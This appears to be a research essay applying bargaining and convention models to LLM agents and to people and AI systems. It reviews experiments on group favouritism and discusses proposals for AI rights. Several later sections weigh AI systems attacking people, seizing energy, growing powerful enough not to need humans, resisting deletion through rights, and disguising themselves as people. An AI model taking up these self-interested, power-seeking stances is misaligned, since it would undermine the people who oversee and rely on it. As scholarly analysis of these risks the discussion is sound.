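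Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out in *Behavior is Not Enough* that agents may converge on the same behaviour because they imitate each other, because they expect certain behaviour of each other, or because cooperation earns them better treatment. To find out which reason applied, they asked each agent after every round what it thought others typically did and what it thought was acceptable.

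Their agents played a public goods game in groups of four, drawn from a population of 12, for 20 rounds. Each agent had 10 points per round and could contribute some of them to the group. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so contributors got back 0.4 of each point they contributed. Over time, agents agreed more closely about what was typical and what was acceptable, though they still agreed more about what was typical.

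Asking the questions changed the agents' behaviour, however. Agents saw their earlier answers when they made later choices, and average contributions rose by between 0.6 and 1.4 points in all four families of models. A question about what is acceptable may lead a model to apply human norms it would not otherwise have applied. The game also differs from bargaining because keeping the points is always an agent's best reply, so a stable level of contributions is not a convention in Young's sense.

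### Group labels and observed behaviour

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) is closer to the models with tags. In the main experiment, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a record of the divisions it had made or received. Chen then asked each agent to make further divisions under different conditions, using 15 models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Favouritism is the points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the points it gives to the member of the other.

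Earlier studies had found that a label alone made language models favour their own group. In these studies, agents divided points between others and could keep none. Chen found the same effect under those conditions, but it shrank when agents could keep points. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a large label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2.

Much of the original effect seems to be a response to how the task is set up. In a test on one model without any history, agents gave all 10 points to one candidate in 54 to 58 per cent of their choices. This share fell to 25 per cent when Chen deleted the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, and to zero when agents could keep points. People asked to divide points between two teams may also guess that the experiment is about taking sides.

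Experience mattered more once giving points had a cost. With GPT-4.1-mini, the label alone produced 1.8 points of favouritism, and the ten earlier rounds added 3.8. Experience added about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents also favoured strangers who carried their own group's label, so they were generalising from what they had seen, as the bargainers do in the model of Axtell and colleagues.

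Chen replaced the real history with invented histories to find out what agents were learning. The table gives the resulting favouritism for some of the models, with labels hidden but the agents' names still visible.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had divided equally | The agent's own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
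| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Agents mostly did what they had seen their group do, even if it favoured the other group. All 15 OpenAI models gave more to the other group when their own group had done so, although the effect was small in the weakest model. This is good evidence that the agents respond to the history they are shown. If they were only repeating a general human tendency to favour one's own side, reversing the history should not have reversed their behaviour.

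A habit from training can decide which norm develops, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. When the agents created their own history, this model divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. Every agent began by dividing equally, so the agents saw only equal divisions and continued to make them. However, the model favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which each group had favoured itself, so it was not free of group bias.

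Claude Opus 5.5 conformed less evenly. It followed a norm of generosity towards the other group but largely refused to follow a norm of favouring its own. Training may therefore limit which conventions an agent will copy, as well as shaping its initial behaviour.

Chen also tested whether agents needed a visible mark to favour their own group. When Chen hid the labels and gave the candidates new names, favouritism almost disappeared in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents that still favoured their group when only the labels were hidden had been recognising individuals. These results fit the basic claim about visible roles in the evolutionary models.

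The size of these effects depends on the wording of the task. Experience had a 3.8-point effect on GPT-4.1-mini, but the effect disappeared when the instructions were in plain prose. Only nine of the models showed the effect under every wording. A result from one model and one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in general.

### Favouritism is not yet a discriminatory convention

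If Blues and Golds each favour their own group to the same degree, both groups may receive equal amounts. Agents who saw an invented history in which their own group favoured the other came closer to a discriminatory convention, because they followed a norm that disadvantaged their group.

But they did so for a different reason than the bargainers in the evolutionary models. A Brown who asks a Blue for 30 is making the best reply to someone who usually demands 70. In Chen's test, an agent divided 10 points in a single decision that nobody could reward or punish, so an agent that cared only about its own points should have kept all 10. After ten rounds, most AI models kept fewer than 3. They were copying what others did, whether or not it earned them more points. Under the replicator dynamics, people also imitate others, but they copy demands that have done well.

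Individual experience could override the group norm. In another invented history, each group favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the one from the other group had been generous. With labels hidden, 11 of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the member of their own group. More capable agents may therefore be less likely to treat a known partner as just another member of a group. Models of tags usually assume that agents do treat partners this way.

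Chen also offered agents a chance to change groups, in an experiment with three groups of four that had different amounts of wealth. Agents received 2,304 offers to move for free. On eight of the 15 models they accepted none, and on six others they accepted at most 10 per cent. These refusals are only weak evidence that opening the upper group to others would do little to undo inequality, because the poor agents had much less to gain by moving than a Red who receives 30 and could receive 70. Agents kept their own wealth whether they moved or not, and on 11 models the poor group had gained more than the rich group during the earlier rounds.

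When their own group treated them badly, agents did leave. In a separate experiment with three groups, two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. On 14 of the 15 models, 92 to 100 per cent of the targeted agents gave up 3 out of 10 points to leave. Agents that moved also adapted to their new label. In the experiment with different amounts of wealth, on 14 models, agents that had changed groups favoured members of their new group when dividing points between strangers.

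### Bargaining in simulated populations

Agents that imitate people can also bargain like them at first and then bargain differently. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave agents profiles based on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and living conditions. The agents then played the ultimatum game.

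In a single round, proposers offered 41 out of 100 on average, within the range of 40 to 50 per cent that people commonly offer. These agents had no earlier bargains to learn from, so the offer must have come from the model's training or from the profiles and instructions. Their resemblance to people is therefore not evidence that fairness developed among the agents.

Guan and colleagues also had 300 pairs of agents play for ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40 out of 100 to 26.9. The refusal rate rose to a peak of 19 per cent in the seventh round, then fell to about 2 per cent in the tenth. The agents moved from near equal division to roughly a 70-30 split without any group tags.

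Proposers seem to have learned to lower their offers, since they could see that lower offers were often accepted. But the models may also have read about this pattern, which Guan and colleagues consider consistent with what people do in repeated ultimatum games. Experimenters could help separate the two explanations by giving agents invented histories. If responders always refused low offers in the history, agents that learn from experience should raise their offers, while agents that follow a remembered pattern should keep lowering them.

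The problem affects the whole field. Chen cites an argument by Barrie and Törnberg that experimenters cannot distinguish behaviour that emerges among language-model agents from behaviour the models learned from their training data. The invented histories partly answer this argument, because changing what an agent observes can reverse what it does. But the tendency to conform could itself have come from human writing.

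None of these experiments had AI agents with visible tags play the Nash demand game. In Chen's task, one agent decides the division alone, so two agents can never lose the points by asking for too much in total. The naming game requires coordination but doesn't give one agent a larger share than the other. An experiment in which tagged agents played the Nash demand game could show whether they settle on equal demands or on a discriminatory convention, and whether exchanging roles changes the result.

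Such an experiment could also show whether agents learn by making their best reply or by conforming to their own group. Suppose an agent in the lower group sees that everyone in its group has demanded 30 from the upper group, but that eight of its last ten partners from the upper group demanded only 50. Demanding 50 would now bring 40 on average, so an agent that makes its best reply should raise its demand, while an agent that conforms would keep demanding 30. A population of conforming agents could stay in an unequal convention even after the upper group had become willing to share equally.

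## What the models predict for AI systems and people

A tenant may one day become a landlord, but a person does not become an AI system or vice versa. Each can usually tell whether it is dealing with a person or an AI system. If people and AI systems bargained on their own behalf, they would therefore resemble two permanent groups with visible tags.

Bargains between AI systems and people would need something to divide. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of an AI system that invents a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it wishes. People own the computers that the system needs to pursue any goal it has. Salib and Goldstein assume that the system has goals of its own, plans ahead and responds to incentives, but they do not assume that it is conscious. Its payoff is therefore whatever helps it reach its goals.

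O'Connor expects inequity between visibly distinct groups that learn from experience. Her survey does not discuss AI, so applying her argument to people and AI systems is an inference. In the 30/50/70 game, people and AI systems could settle on 50 each, on 70 for people and 30 for AI systems, or on the reverse.

Young's result for exchanged roles would not apply to bargaining between people and AI systems, because it relies on the same kinds of bargainer appearing on both sides. His result for fixed roles might apply, but it predicts equal division only if the two sides are alike, and people and AI systems differ in almost everything that affects shares in these models.

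### What each side has without a deal

Fallbacks currently favour people by a wide margin, because an AI system has nothing if a bargain fails. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law treats the system as property, which its owner may copy, alter or delete. It cannot make an enforceable contract, so anyone who promises it something can break the promise, and its owner can take whatever it earns.

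Owners, by contrast, can replace the system. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, while those of a more valuable replacement overlap by 80 per cent. Suppose a replacement would bring the owner 55 of the 100 units at stake. In the 30/50/70 game, the owner would then refuse 30 and 50, so the only possible convention would give the owner 70.

An AI system could also have the advantage if it had its own income and several customers, because it could withstand losing one bargain while people who had come to depend on it could not. In the extreme case, each side's fallback is what it could expect to gain by fighting. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 per cent of the original resources from war, which leaves 20 per cent to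 divide if they stay at peace.

Salib and Goldstein do not say how the two sides would divide those 20 units. The table shows the division in their example under the Nash bargaining solution, for different chances of the AI side winning.

| AI side's chance of winning | Expected from war: AI side, people | Shares at peace: AI side, people |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20, 60 | 30, 70 |
| 50% | 40, 40 | 50, 50 |
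| 75% | 60, 20 | 70, 30 |
| 100% | 80, 0 | 90, 10 |

Both sides prefer peace to war in every row, even when one of them receives only 10. Avoiding war therefore does not by itself prevent a hierarchy with either side on top.

### Access to past bargains

A company that runs an AI system could give it the records of millions of bargains, while most people remember only a few of their own. In Young's model, the better-informed side holds out for longer. If fallbacks are added to his formula, and both sides care only about the amount they receive, the long-run share is

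*AI share = AI fallback + (100 − both fallbacks) × AI sample ÷ (AI sample + people's sample)*

| Fallbacks: AI side, people | AI share with equal samples | AI share with nine times the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 0, 40 | 30 | 54 |
| 40, 40 | 50 | 58 |
| 40, 0 | 70 | 94 |

Information can thus outweigh a weak fallback, as in the second row, but it affects only what remains after each side has received its fallback. When both sides have a fallback of 40, a sample nine times as large gains a side only 8 units.

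People also differ greatly in how much they know about past bargains, and in Young's model a few poorly informed people can lower what everyone else on their side receives. A public record of the terms that AI systems had accepted would help prevent this. If a company erased its system's memory after each conversation, people could even gain the advantage.

### Copies and speed of learning

The number of AI systems is hard to compare with the number of people, because copies of a system may not behave like separate individuals. Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. This changes two earlier arguments about group size.

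In the cultural Red King effect, the smaller group learns faster and often concedes. If AI systems outnumbered people nine to one and everyone met at random, nine in ten of a person's bargains would be with AI systems, while only one in ten of an AI system's would be with people. People would therefore learn faster. But if a thousand copies of an AI system each bargained ten times and shared the results, every copy could learn from 10,000 bargains, and the larger group would then learn faster.

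The second argument comes from Hwang and colleagues, who found that a large lower class of independent people rarely overturns a convention by chance. An underclass of identical AI systems would not have this disadvantage. If copies always made the same decision and each had a 10 per cent chance of defying the convention, they would all defy it together about one time in ten, however many there were.

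Learning quickly does not always lead to concessions. The table shows what an AI system would learn to demand if it made its best reply before people changed their demands.

| People who first ask for 30, 50 and 70 | System's average from asking for 30 | From asking for 50 | From asking for 70 | What it learns to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 30 | 25 | 14 | 30 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 30 | 45 | 7 | 50 |
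| 60%, 20%, 20% | 30 | 40 | 42 | 70 |

A fast learner would accommodate people who held out for a lot and exploit people who usually accepted the first offer. If most people began by asking for half, it would also ask for half.

A system that uses more past bargains can be slower to change its demands. If it responds only to its last ten, it changes its demands quickly, but a few unusual partners can sway it. New bargains have much less effect on a system that uses a million past ones, even if it can analyse the whole record in a second.

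A company could also prevent its system from learning. If it fixed the system's demand at 70 before releasing it, people's best reply would be to demand 30. The company would have committed itself, like the driver in O'Connor's comparison who throws away the steering wheel. If the company kept the 70, the resulting hierarchy would be between its owners and everyone else.

### Ease of recognition

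An unequal convention also requires each side to recognise whether the other is a person or an AI system. In a written conversation, an AI system might pass for a person. If people normally took 70 out of 100 from AI systems and shared equally with one another, a system that passed for a person and behaved like one would get 50 from people instead of 30. People would then benefit from rules that required AI systems to identify themselves.

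If AI systems had the advantage, people would be the ones with a reason to disguise themselves. A person might use software to pass as an AI system and ask for half. Clear labels would help AI systems keep their 70. A labelling rule may have other good purposes, such as preventing fraud, but it preserves the information a discriminatory convention depends on, whichever side benefits.

In the simulations by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues, misidentifying members of the upper group weakened an unequal convention more than misidentifying members of the lower group did. This suggests that AI systems that occasionally passed as people would do little to undo a convention that favoured people. The same would hold for people whom AI systems mistook for other AI systems, if the convention favoured AI systems.

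### Contract rights as a basis for peace

Salib and Goldstein ask whether people and AI systems would trade at all or try to destroy each other first, a question that comes before how they would divide the gains from trade. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if neither attacked than if both did.

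Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. In their example, people then exploit the systems, which obey because fighting would bring them only 1,000. People get 3,500 and AI systems get 1,500. This is a stable hierarchy of people over AI systems, but Salib and Goldstein consider it fragile. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving AI systems the 1,000 needed to keep them from fighting would leave people with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. AI systems might also expect people to withdraw the right later.

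Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts could enforce many small agreements, such as one to exchange computing time for a vaccine, but not a single agreement to keep the peace, because no court would be left to punish a side that successfully broke it. In the model, each side gets 3 from every completed exchange and would have 1 without it. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

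The model assumes that both sides gain equally from trade. Each exchange creates 4 units, which a 70/30 convention would divide into 2.8 and 1.2, bringing the two sides' totals to 3.8 and 2.2 per exchange. The disadvantaged side would need 2,273 exchanges before trade became worth more than an attack. An unequal convention could therefore coexist with peace, but it would give that side less reason to keep the peace.

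Salib and Goldstein do not account for the two sides valuing future gains less than present ones, and say that doing so would generally increase the number of exchanges needed. But if the two sides value the future little enough, no number of exchanges is sufficient. The same is true if trade is likely enough to end. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that trade ends for good after each exchange, the two sides can expect 1,000 exchanges and 3,000 units each, less than an attack would bring. For trade to be worth more than an attack, the chance must be below 1 in 1,667 if they gain equally, and below 1 in 2,273 for the disadvantaged side under the 70/30 convention.

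Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than an attack, because a side that tries to trade while the other attacks gets nothing. The outcome therefore depends on trust. They recommend granting AI systems rights early, while people still have to give something up to do so, to show that people intend to cooperate.

### How much people could charge

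Trade would continue only if people had something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI systems became better at every task. They describe Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the work herself would cost $500 in lost earnings. An AI system short of computing power might hire people to maintain its computers for the same reason.

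This shows that a bargain is possible, but it doesn't determine the price. If Betty could earn $100 elsewhere in that hour, any fee between $100 and $500 would benefit both her and Alice. Her fee of $300 divides the $400 gain equally, but a convention that gave Alice 70 per cent would leave Betty with a fee of $220. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems might pay people well for valuable work. The bargaining models suggest that people could also end up with little more than they would have earned elsewhere.

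Rights would affect each side's share as well as the prospect of peace. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own the model weights (the numbers that determine how a system behaves) and computing resources they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. In the formula above, if people had a fallback of 40 and both sides were equally well informed, raising the AI side's fallback from 0 to 40 would increase its share from 30 to 50.

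People could still gain if trade created enough wealth. If their share fell from 70 to 50 per cent, the total would have to grow by more than 40 per cent before they benefited. Salib and Goldstein are right that trade can make both sides better off, but the two sides would still have conflicting interests over how to divide the gains.

### Critics of AI rights

*Consider granting AIs freedom* supports giving AI systems control over themselves and the right to make contracts, but accepts that this appears risky. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports that some experts fear such rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. It responds that human rights often conflict too, and that legal systems have ways of balancing them. Such balancing could work only while the AI system remained subject to the law.

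Salib and Goldstein themselves describe a more serious danger. A moderately powerful system might use its rights to become wealthy, then use that wealth to become so powerful that it no longer feared people or needed to trade with them. O'Connor's simulations contain a milder form of this process, in which a group's gains from one bargain improve its fallback position in the next. A 2026 paper states the worry in its title, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*.

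Salib and Goldstein respond by combining rights with duties. For example, the law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use computing power. An off-switch would not have to work every time, they add, since even an unreliable one would make an attack riskier. They also oppose giving AI systems rights to reproduce freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They justify these limits by the need to prevent conflict, but the limits would also restrict the AI side's numbers, capability and control over information, all of which can affect its bargaining position.

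### When there is nothing to bargain over

None of this applies if one side can take everything. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, which people cannot reliably control but which would still suffer significant losses in a fight. If an AI system were certain to win without losses, its fallback would be the whole 100, and no division could give it more.

Trade can also fail because of what people need to survive. If computer chips are the scarce resource, people can work for an AI system without using up what it needs most. If energy is scarce, people and the system compete for it. Salib and Goldstein think the system would then do better to seize the energy and let people starve.

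At present, owners have the advantage over their AI systems, because they can usually command them without offering anything in return. O'Connor discusses the philosopher Charles Mills, who described a "racial contract" among white people that excluded everyone else. The bargaining models do not represent this kind of exclusion, because they let both groups make demands. Laws that treat AI systems as property are likewise agreements among people. The models might help explain how people divide the benefits of owning AI, but the AI systems would not take part in that bargaining.

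Another difficulty is that behaviour spreads in training because the developer rewards it, whereas under the replicator dynamics a demand spreads because it brings a high payoff to those who make it. If developers rewarded systems for asking for nothing, the systems would learn to do so, however badly this served any other goals they had. The result might look like an extreme discriminatory convention, but a few unusual demands could not overturn it, because it would change only if developers changed what they rewarded.

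If training fully succeeded, an AI system might have no goals except those its owner gave it. There would then be no second party in the bargain who could receive too small a share. The models therefore predict a hierarchy between people and AI systems only if training is imperfect, as Salib and Goldstein assume, or if developers deliberately create systems with interests of their own.

### Systems that already favour equal division

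Human writing might also give AI systems a strong tendency to share equally, like the one GPT-6 Astra showed when it divided points between two candidates in Chen's experiment. If every AI system began by asking people for half, people would do best to ask for half too. The systems would gain nothing by lowering their demands unless many people insisted on 70.

A system that shares points equally between two others might not claim half for itself. An assistant trained to serve its user could consider it inappropriate to request computing time for itself. Chen's invented histories also show that agents can follow unequal norms when they see others doing so. So a tendency to divide equally may influence the first convention without ensuring that it lasts.

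In 2019, Santos and colleagues modelled fairness in mixed populations of people and artificial agents. The demand game shows how a minority of such agents could change what people do to one another. Suppose that a human population is in the fractious state, and that people cannot distinguish artificial agents from other people. The agents always ask for half and make up a fraction *f* of everyone's partners. High and Low do equally well when 3/7 of partners ask for 30, so someone who asks for half averages

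*50 × (3/7 + f)*

Asking for half earns more than 30 once *f* passes about 0.17. People who ask for half then do better than those who demand 30 or 70, and the fractious state breaks down. The agents can cause this because they keep asking for half even while it earns them less. If people can recognise the agents by a tag, however, they can learn to ask them for half and continue to demand 30 or 70 from each other, which would stop fairness from spreading.

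### Bargaining for human clients

AI agents may bargain for people more often than against them. The same assistant could represent a landlord in one negotiation and a tenant in the next, so it would exchange roles even if its clients never did. Under a convention that gives landlords 70 and tenants 30, an assistant that worked equally often for each side would average 50, but its clients would still get unequal shares.

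The exchange could still remove one source of inequality. If landlords and tenants used assistants with access to the same records, neither side would know more than the other about past bargains. If the two sides were otherwise alike, the stable division in Young's model would be an equal split.

Differences between the clients would remain, however well informed their assistants are. A tenant who cannot risk losing the farm might tell an assistant to accept a small but certain share, while a landlord with savings could tell another to hold out for more.

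An assistant could preserve discrimination without any bias of its own. Suppose women have usually received 30 when bargaining with men, and men's assistants continue to ask for 70. A woman's assistant then does best by asking for 30, and better records would only make it more certain of this. Hiding the clients' gender could help, but not if the assistants could infer it from other information.

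How two copies of one model bargain also depends on what they know about their clients. If they have identical information and neither knows which side it represents, each can expect the other to make the same demand and so ask for half, as Barrett and colleagues suggest people may do in the laboratory. If one copy knows that it represents the landlord and the other knows that it represents the tenant, they can follow the rule "landlord 70, tenant 30" without wasting anything.

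If only some people could afford an assistant, the main division would be between people who had one and people who didn't. Under Young's formula, a landlord whose assistant sampled nine times as many bargains as an unassisted tenant would receive 90 per cent of the harvest. The gains would go to the landlord, though an observer might describe this as AI gaining power over people.

### Observations that would test the predictions

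Researchers could test most of these predictions by having people and AI systems play the Nash demand game repeatedly. The AI systems' payoffs would need to be something useful to them, such as computing time for a separate task.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, visible groups can keep unequal conventions | Some populations settle on 70/30, and the split continues after new people and systems replace the original ones | Populations return to equal division even after starting with unequal histories |
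| A better fallback brings a larger share | Shares change when researchers raise what one side gets without a deal | The systems keep making the same demands after the change |
| Fast learners respond to people's first demands | The same system accepts less from demanding people and asks more of undemanding ones | Its demands do not depend on how people bargain |
| Better records favour the side that has them | Giving people the same records as the AI systems narrows the gap | The gap stays the same although both sides use the records |
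| Unequal conventions need recognisable groups | Hiding who is an AI system makes the split disappear | The same individuals remain disadvantaged when nobody can identify their group |
| Shared assistants remove only some inequality between clients | Differences due to information disappear, while those due to fallbacks remain | Clients with poor fallbacks do as well as everyone else |

The argument about contract rights is harder to test, because nobody can safely stage a conflict between people and powerful AI systems. Researchers could give AI agents a simulated choice between trading and attacking, and vary whether the agents could enforce their contracts. If the agents attacked less often when they could enforce contracts, that would support Salib and Goldstein's account of incentives. If they never attacked, even when contracts were unenforceable, their training might explain the peace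 better than contract rights would.

Researchers would also need to repeat these tests with differently trained systems. If two systems faced the same partners and payoffs but one always asked for 30 and the other for 50, the developers' choices would explain more about those demands than the bargaining models would.
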